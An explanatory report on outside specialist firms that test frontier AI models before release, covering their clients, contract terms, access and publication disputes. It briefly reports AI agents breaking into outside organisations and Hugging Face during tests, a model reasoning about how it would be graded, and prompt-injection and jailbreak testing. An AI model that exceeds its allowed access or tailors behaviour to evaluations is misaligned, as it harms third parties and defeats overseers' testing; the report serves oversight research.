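# Specialist contractors and smaller third-party testers of frontier AI models

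## Who the specialist testers are and how they differ from other outside checkers

Specialist testers are outside firms and nonprofits that examine new AI models for one kind of danger, by arrangement with the company that built the model. Some employ virologists to assess how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and others employ hackers to test whether it can break into computer systems. Red-teaming firms look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its maker wants it to withhold. The testers' clients are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the testing happens in the last few weeks before a model's release.

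Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can lose this status as more capable ones appear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for deeper outside scrutiny of AI companies, stops counting a model as frontier once it trails the best by more than a year.

### Why developers look for dangerous abilities before release

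A model that can help a student rescue a failed experiment can also help someone with worse intentions, and one that finds flaws in a programmer's code will find them in a bank's. Developers rarely know in advance how capable a new model will be at such tasks, so they have to measure it. They also have to keep measuring, because old results quickly go out of date. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models scored 27% in August 2025 and 76% that November on capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. By the following September, OpenAI had retired its in-house set of these tasks because its newest models solved so many that the score was no longer useful.

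How a developer responds to the results depends on its own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and several competitors have policies with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole engineering cycle without a person. For cyberattacks, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

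In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated its flagship model Critical for cyberattack and High for biology and chemistry. The Critical rating required OpenAI to guard Astra inside the company too, well before launch, with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did with tools. A test that finished just before release would therefore have come too late.

Developers often act without conclusive proof. OpenAI treats Astra's High rating in biology as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's ASL-3 threshold (*System card*, 2025). When a decision depends on what nobody could rule out, how hard the testers tried matters a great deal.

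Testers usually work on a snapshot, a version of the model saved before release. If the snapshot's safeguards are on, they can hide what the model is able to do, because a refusal is scored the same as a wrong answer. Safeguards are the measures against harmful use, both the refusals that the developer trains into the model and the classifiers, which are separate filters that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. OpenAI had this problem with 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how, which it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that Deloitte later took over. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The expert baseline was 80%, so Astra was below the experts by the first score and above them by the second.

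Testers can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, calls such a version "railfree". Testers also need elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability. This work has no clear stopping point. OpenAI acknowledges that its own results and those of its outside testers are a lower bound on what a model can do, and that more time or different tools might reveal more.

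The results appear in a system card, which some developers call a model card or model report. The developer publishes it with a model to describe the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Most frontier developers now publish one, and these documents regularly cover misuse in biology and chemistry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three of the most detailed from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and describes what each included about its methods and what it left out.

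### Why they go outside the company

The plainest reason to use specialist testers is their knowledge. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that the main obstacle for a novice trying to make a biological weapon is a lack of laboratory skill, much of which is not written down. Testing for that skill takes questions that only a practitioner could write. SecureBio had virologists write and review 322 troubleshooting problems, each with four to ten statements. A solver gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. The problems are so narrow that the 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%.

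Specialist knowledge is less of a reason to use outside testers for cyberattacks, because the developers have skilled hackers of their own. OpenAI's in-house experts had Astra attack a widely used, well-defended browser and deliberately gave it no hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. Even so, OpenAI had Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, run a separate hacking evaluation.

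The reason for outside testing here is that a developer is a poor judge of its own product. Brundage and colleagues argue that staff who built a system have blind spots about its risks, and that a cohesive team can talk itself out of its doubts. They also argue that launch dates put safety staff under pressure to narrow the question or sign off early. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessors as protection against blind spots and self-confirmation, but does not mention commercial pressure.

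A similar problem arises with jailbreaking, because OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and a model may learn to resist that attacker in particular. OpenAI guards against this by keeping some attackers out of training, but attacks from another organisation are a stricter test. Gray Swan, a firm that builds such attacks, tried 1,810 indirect prompt injections on Astra. In these attacks, instructions planted in a web page or file are meant to divert an AI agent that reads it. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

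Outsiders who test several companies' models can also compare them. SecureBio reported that Astra's scores on its virology tests were the highest it had observed. A developer that had seen only its own models could not have said this with the same authority.

Outside testers lack the resources for some work. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Testing this takes computing infrastructure that few organisations outside the large AI companies have. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, asked outside assessors to review the methods and results, and changed its procedure in response to some of their advice. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and tools that developers have.

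### What sets a specialist tester apart

A specialist tester can be defined as an outside organisation that has agreed with a developer to examine a particular model for one domain of danger, such as biology, cyberattack or jailbreaking, and whose own people judge what they find. An engagement is the agreed piece of work, with its scope, access, dates, payment and publication terms.

Individual expert red-teamers do not count as specialist testers because they are not organisations. Red-teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and developers recruit scientists, linguists and security researchers individually to do it. OpenAI separates this from what it calls subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of experts to take a helpful-only model through biological scenarios they had devised, and to score how much it would help an expert like themselves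 and how much it would help a novice. These experts may know as much as SecureBio's staff, but they answered OpenAI's survey, and OpenAI drew the conclusion. A specialist firm reuses its own tests across models and sometimes publishes its own work, as Irregular did with *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release in some of the same domains. The specialists work outside government and sell their services to these institutes as well as to developers. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), the nonprofit's review of its year, mentions a contract with CAISI for biological research and development and a part in another for the EU's AI Office. Irregular describes the UK government as a partner.

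METR and Apollo Research are harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues group them with SecureBio and Irregular as specialised private evaluators focused on particular risks, which is reasonable given their legal form and size. But METR and Apollo study a model's general autonomy or conduct, while SecureBio studies what it can do in a virology laboratory. METR's best-known measurement is the length of task that a model can complete on its own, whatever the field. Apollo looks for scheming, where a model deceives the people who oversee it. The distinction is only rough, because an AI agent that starts hacking without instructions raises concerns about both its conduct and a specific capability.

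Auditors differ more sharply from specialist testers. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term for evaluation, verification and auditing. In their terms, evaluation measures the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, and verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, which gives others grounds to rely on them. A frontier AI auditor in their sense would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, and would have deep access to non-public information. They judged in January 2026 that no such auditing yet existed, though they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples of the lowest of their four levels. They also suggest treating the system card as the counterpart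 of a company's financial statements. SecureBio and Irregular supply some of the results in system cards, but no auditor yet signs off on the cards.

### Three cases at the edge

A firm that only licenses a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, falls outside the definition because the developer runs the questions, scores the answers and decides what the score means. The supplier may never see the model. Several organisations in the Astra system card are in this position. Dyno Therapeutics developed a test on the packaging of viral vectors, which gene therapists use to deliver DNA. Another test used Velocity Bio's unpublished laboratory measurements on 411 variants of a human protein. OpenAI ran both tests and set the pass marks after internal discussion and advice from outside experts.

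Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers and also carries out its own pre-release assessments. The Astra card includes a result of each kind. OpenAI ran the 322 virology questions itself and got 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. It compared this with a threshold of 31%, OpenAI's estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. SecureBio ran its virology test separately and reported 57.8%, excluding the questions the model refused. The gap is small here, but only SecureBio's figure is an outsider's judgement of Astra, so a reader who sees SecureBio's name beside a number needs to know who ran the test. SecureBio also states that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its benchmarks and evaluations in model cards or risk policies, but a citation may mean only that the developer licensed a test.

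Deloitte's work for Anthropic is harder to classify. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Among seven developers it found one, Anthropic's. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply people for AI work, provided the participants. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric that followed the key steps towards a weapon. Anthropic then interpreted the grades alongside its other tests and wrote the conclusion about ASL-3.

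Deloitte only just meets the definition. Its people graded plans that participants had produced with a particular model, which takes expertise and leaves room for disagreement. SepalAI and Mercor made no such judgements, so they fall outside the definition. But Deloitte assessed only the plans, and Anthropic alone judged what they implied about the model's danger.

The last case is a company that tries a new model in its own product. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published a testimonial from the makers of Devin, an AI coding agent, who had put the model into their software and reported excellent results on their internal benchmark. A security company could do the same with a product that finds software flaws, and its results would bear directly on how dangerous the model was. But the company would be a customer checking whether the model improved its product, with no reason to dwell on misuse,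 and the developer would choose which testimonials to publish. Such a company becomes a specialist tester if the developer engages it to find out how much harm the model could do, even if it uses the same software.

### The main organisations

The table lists organisations that meet the definition on the evidence of developers' own documents, the testers' accounts or independent surveys.

| Organisation | Domain | Legal form | Developers that name it |
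|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Nonprofit | OpenAI, as a tester; Mueller and Donoughe add citations by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
| Deloitte, including the former Gryphon Scientific | Biology | Consultancy | Anthropic, as a grader; OpenAI, for Gryphon's questions |
| Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs | Cyberattack | Venture-backed company | OpenAI and Meta; Irregular also reports work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
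| Gray Swan | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Company | OpenAI |
| FAR.AI | Safeguards, including jailbreaks | Nonprofit | None given by Brundage and colleagues, who list it |
| Haize Labs | Safeguards, including jailbreaks | Company | None given by Brundage and colleagues, who list it |

OpenAI is prominent in the last column partly because it tends to name its outside testers. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without identifying them, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Testers who have signed confidentiality agreements may be unable to disclose their involvement, so the full list is certainly longer.

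Irregular has the widest range of clients among the hacking specialists. *Introducing Frontier AI Security* cites OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, a paper with Anthropic on protecting models while they run, and Google DeepMind researchers' use of Irregular's testing platform. The Indian Express reported in August 2026 that Meta had used Irregular too. The report was about tests in which Irregular's error gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta access to the internet, and the models broke into outside organisations. In its account of the incident, OpenAI still described Irregular as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners.

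### From expert panels to named firms

In 2023 the great majority of outside testers were individuals. OpenAI asked experts to red-team GPT-4 before its launch, and Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts who probed its models for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI says it has also supported independent evaluations of early model snapshots since the GPT-4 launch, so the two kinds of testing began at about the same time.

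OpenAI then gathered its contacts into a Red Teaming Network, with experts from many fields, and the number of testers grew. It reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it had worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before releasing GPT-4o in 2024. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and had several months with snapshots from different stages of training. A group like this is well suited to finding unexpected failures across languages and cultures, but less obviously suited to establishing whether a model has crossed a threshold in virology.

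By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI was drawing the distinction itself. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at the company, separated the Red Teaming Network from third-party assessments by specialists in particular issues. She gave the government institutes as an example of such specialists and treated independent research as a third category. She also said that, as the number of evaluators grew, there was no clear framework for deciding which of them to trust, and on what. That December, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an invitation to outside researchers, listed red-teamers, third-party testing organisations and the two government institutes separately.

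System cards began naming specialist testers in 2025. OpenAI credited Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular, in its cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. SecureBio tripled its headcount that year and began licensing its tests, a change Mueller and Donoughe describe as a move from bespoke projects towards an ecosystem. The Astra card of September 2026 has separate, named passages for SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and the UK institute. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, has a section on external testing. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

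## How a developer engages a testing firm

The developer decides whether a model needs outside testing, whom to ask and what to ask for. The tester has more say once the work is under way, because it usually chooses its own methods and judges the results. Control over what the public reads is less settled. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators openly disputed it with Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers that had promised them editorial freedom.

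### Four kinds of work

Developers commission four kinds of work, and the tester's influence over the conclusion depends on which one it is doing.

A testing firm has the least influence when it only supplies a test. SecureBio co-developed several automated tests for Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to the reference page *SecureBio*. In one set, built with Deloitte and Signature Science, an AI agent works through long virology tasks. Another test checks whether a model could get dangerous DNA orders past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic used the scores in its own assessment and drew the conclusions.

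A tester can also run the test and report the score itself, as SecureBio and Irregular did with Astra. OpenAI's biology panel for GPT-5 instead did open-ended probing, which has no answer key. Experts working this way can find dangers that nobody thought to write a question about, but one panel's impressions are hard to compare with another's.

The remaining kind of work is a review of the developer's own method, and the reviewer may never use the model. METR published a summary of its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments in October 2025. For a review of an Anthropic risk report that same month, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff, and tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development.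 METR thought the survey on model use that Anthropic cited gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI describes three kinds of work: independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, instead sorted outside assessments by whether their purpose was confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

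Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, which exposes scoring errors and results that change when the prompt changes slightly. But this takes a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, and the Forum concedes that both are often hard to get. An assessor can also examine whether a test measures what the developer claims. This might reveal that a hacking exercise rewards solving puzzles more than skill at real attacks, but it will miss faults that appear only when someone runs the test. Finally, an assessor can check the argument that leads from the results to the decision to release. This catches circular reasoning and selective evidence, but it relies on documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

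To test robustness, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's to see whether the conclusion holds. SecureBio's own virology tests and Gray Swan's attacks on safeguards do this. Supplementation adds expertise or extra staff to the developer's internal testing. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating the developer's safety claims, so a firm that does only supplementation has not checked them.

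The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, and that a model close to one might need robustness work too. That is a sensible way to use scarce testers, but the developer measures the distance to the threshold itself, usually before outside testers are involved. If its own tests understate the danger, it may skip the outside testing that would have revealed the mistake.

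### Choosing the tester and the scope

The developer selects the firm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, starting with expertise in how evaluations go wrong and independence, which rules out holding equity in the developer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the other two requirements as access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, so a developer may have few firms to choose from.

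A developer can also control who is on the testing team. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team. A tester's main power at this stage is to refuse. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate.

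The two sides then negotiate the scope, which covers the questions to answer, the model versions to examine and the time available. OpenAI has said that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing starts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow.

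The developer has the stronger position in this negotiation because it owns the model. METR's agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 is an example. METR had published a proposal for assessing how a developer's agents might misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, noticed by Mother Jones, that the agreed work was less expansive than that. In the first phase, METR would study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could set its own priorities within that run but could not study others.

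### Confidentiality, access and the testing itself

The tester accepts confidentiality terms before it sees anything private. In October 2026 Reuters described a contract it had seen between an AI developer and an evaluation firm. Some contracts of this kind include language that can bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies ask this of most suppliers, and a clause that protects training secrets is easy to defend. But the same information can matter for judging how dangerous a model is, and a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

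Testers also have their own confidentiality rules. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, describes six levels, from public to information that only a walled-off group of staff may see. The policy covers model access, METR's relationships with developers, and its funding.

The developer decides what access to grant. The Frontier Model Forum's principle is that an assessor should get only the minimum information it needs, and should first show that it can keep that information safe. But a tester may not know what it needs until it has started. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found this when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and a more complete set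 of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers praised the access they eventually got. A tester working to a fixed launch date might have had to stop after the first visit.

A tester that uses its own methods largely controls the testing itself. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio also plants canary strings, distinctive bits of text that help it trace leaked questions, and forbids developers to train on any part of its tests.

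### The draft and the developer's review

The developer normally sees the results before the public does. When SecureBio runs private tests for a developer, it withholds the solutions and scoring information, and it reports only overall statistics so that nobody can train a model to pass particular tasks.

If the tester is writing a public report, the developer also gets a draft. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information for it to redact. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The delay makes sense when a finding is a working jailbreak, which others could use if it were published at once. But it also gives the developer some control over when the report appears, and a report published weeks after launch can no longer affect the decision to release.

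The review can influence a report even if the developer never demands a change. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Few evaluators have acknowledged this pressure so openly, and contract terms can't fully remove it.

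The developer summarises the tester's work in its system card, and the tester may also publish its own account if the contract allows. SecureBio prefers to have both where disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer's summary is not the only version and readers can see SecureBio's findings in context. For example, it released its own report on GPT-5.5.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

AEF-1 is a standard for independent assessments written by SecureBio and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Because evaluators wrote it for themselves, it binds a developer only to the terms that the developer's contract repeats. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard under five headings.

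The heading on access and resources covers whether the tester has enough to work with. SecureBio tests snapshots as close as possible to the version the public will use, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests a helpful-only version with the filters off, but the developer can refuse. If SecureBio thinks a refusal has weakened the assessment, it says so in its public report.

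To avoid conflicts of interest, SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on the results. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does other assessments without payment, and discloses which arrangement applied. It also does not let developers have organisational or financial control over its work.

Under the clause on analytic autonomy, SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. Developers see a draft in advance so they can identify confidential business information, but SecureBio gives them no general right of approval.

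SecureBio commits to publishing which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, the results, and which model versions it had access to and for how long. If its access was too limited, it explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. Without these details, a low score is nearly impossible to interpret.

The last heading, on sensitive information, limits the others. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and anything hazardous. To judge what is hazardous, it checks a refusal set called BioTIER, consults people in academia, civil society and government, or does both. Developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

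All this is SecureBio's account of its own conduct. An outsider can check some of it, such as whether a report discloses its funding, but not whether a developer pressed for a change to the draft.

### The talks over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic soon named the first, Accenture's AI business Faculty. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

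The terms discussed in private were less generous, according to Reuters. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, though Reuters had only one source for this.

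Anthropic replied that the claim about significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may have described some. Anthropic said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

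Neither reply conflicts with the contract that Reuters saw. A developer can give up its veto over a report's conclusions but keep one over confidential facts, and if it defines confidentiality broadly enough, it can use the second veto to block most of what the first would have covered. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without agreed standards, developers control the access that evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what evaluators report. Evaluators had already published their minimum conditions in September, in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

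### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced a system with three tiers of access. The terms in the table come from a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Tier | Who is in it | What they see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | What they need for a narrowly scoped investigation | Anthropic, which must approve |
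| Middle | Reuters names nobody | More information than the lowest tier | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| Highest | Six METR employees | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly |

The METR team has Anthropic hardware and office space, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The team is also kept separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

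METR's new rights do not guarantee that the public will see its evidence. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) examines a METR assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could therefore publish a criticism based on private figures, which is a real gain, but Brinsa objects that readers got the verdict without most of the evidence.

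SecureBio's place in the lowest tier is harder to reconcile with its stated practice. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reports that evaluators at this level need approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, describes the same condition and names SecureBio. Yet SecureBio's own rules only let developers mark confidential passages, whereas a right of approval would let Anthropic withhold the whole review for any reason.

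The two positions may be technically compatible. SecureBio promises to follow its principles in every "model assessment", and reviewing a chapter of a risk report is arguably something else, since SecureBio is judging Anthropic's reasoning rather than testing a model. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved approval for new firms, which is harder to reconcile with SecureBio's history. SecureBio had already helped to build tests for Anthropic and had published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic calls all its partnerships other than METR's early-stage, and says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Until then, SecureBio can publish its findings on that chapter only if Anthropic agrees.

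### OpenAI's agreements in November

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire specialises in analysing their inner workings. The protocols cover scoping, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but the terms vary by evaluator.

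Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them. According to Apollo's account of the publication rules, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

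Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one engineer, but it also means that Apollo may be unable to publish a problem that an employee reports.

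Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, said OpenAI was quietly retreating from that promise. OpenAI answered that no standards existed for this kind of work, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected its relationships with them to deepen.

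Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements but agreed that they fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's agreement resembled contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, that is closer to supplementation than to an independent check. OpenAI's first phase focuses on alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends) and on safeguards during training and internal use. SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan are not among the four signatories of the November agreements, which therefore do not set the terms for their tests of biology, hacking and jailbreaks.

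## What access testers receive

Specialist testers usually work outside the developer's offices and send the model questions and hacking tasks through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Testers who use the same API can still get different amounts of time and different versions of the model. Scores from a month with a helpful-only version are not comparable to scores from a week with a heavily guarded one.

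A tester's access has six parts: the model snapshot, the state of its safeguards, how much of its reasoning the tester can see, the tools and usage limits, the information the developer shares, and the time available. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) group these into model access, model information and time frame, and doubt that more of one can make up for a lack of another.

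### The parts of access

**Snapshot.** A model can change a good deal in its last weeks before release, so an early snapshot may differ from the released model. OpenAI gave SecureBio several snapshots of GPT-5.6 Sol. The main results in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from one "stated to be" the representative launch candidate, which suggests that SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during testing, which invalidates earlier results, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their systems are overloaded.

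OpenAI turned off the biology classifiers for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model still had its trained refusals. It answered almost everything on the knowledge tests, but fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at a task about evading DNA-order screening. It refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version, which attempted a DNA-screening task that the launch candidate refused.

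With the classifiers off, though, a tester can't see how well the released product will block dangerous requests. SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse after launch, because classifiers would block some requests. It tested Sol's safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can help a tester tell whether a model doesn't know the answer or is holding back. It can also show when a model has guessed that it is being tested. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used another model to read Sol's reasoning. Sol reasoned about how it would be graded on some evaluations, and did so more than GPT-5.5 across one group of them. OpenAI warns that such reasoning can undermine a result.

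An outside tester who receives only a model's answers can't make this check. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators rarely see the chain of thought, and that trial arrangements tended to supply fixed examples rather than the reasoning behind every answer.

**Tools.** A model that can run code and search the web will solve tasks that it would fail from memory. SecureBio tested Sol both with and without Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Irregular used its own agent software. The developer and the tester also have to agree on what the tools can reach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Claude models got into three organisations' systems through a live internet connection that Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

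Usage limits matter because testers need many tries to find rare failures. Suppose a model helps with a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries. A tester who can make only 100 tries has about a 90% chance of missing this failure, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Brundage and colleagues describe some developers' limits as "crushingly low" and mention software faults that appear only after hours of testing.

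Special treatment can be a disadvantage in some tests. An attacker may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether a developer would notice, a tester needs ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't recognise, and a promise that the developer won't punish it for breaking the terms of use.

A developer can give testers information about its training data, the product's settings, its own test results and its safeguards. Seeing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can let testers tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because of an instruction. Even a yes-or-no answer can help. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which gave METR some reassurance without revealing those results. OpenAI also gave SecureBio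 suggestions for getting the best performance from Sol.

**Time.** The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how its signatories should assess severe risks, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included only six weekdays. Its three scientists spent about 22 hours in total in open-ended conversation with the model. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

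### Three levels of access

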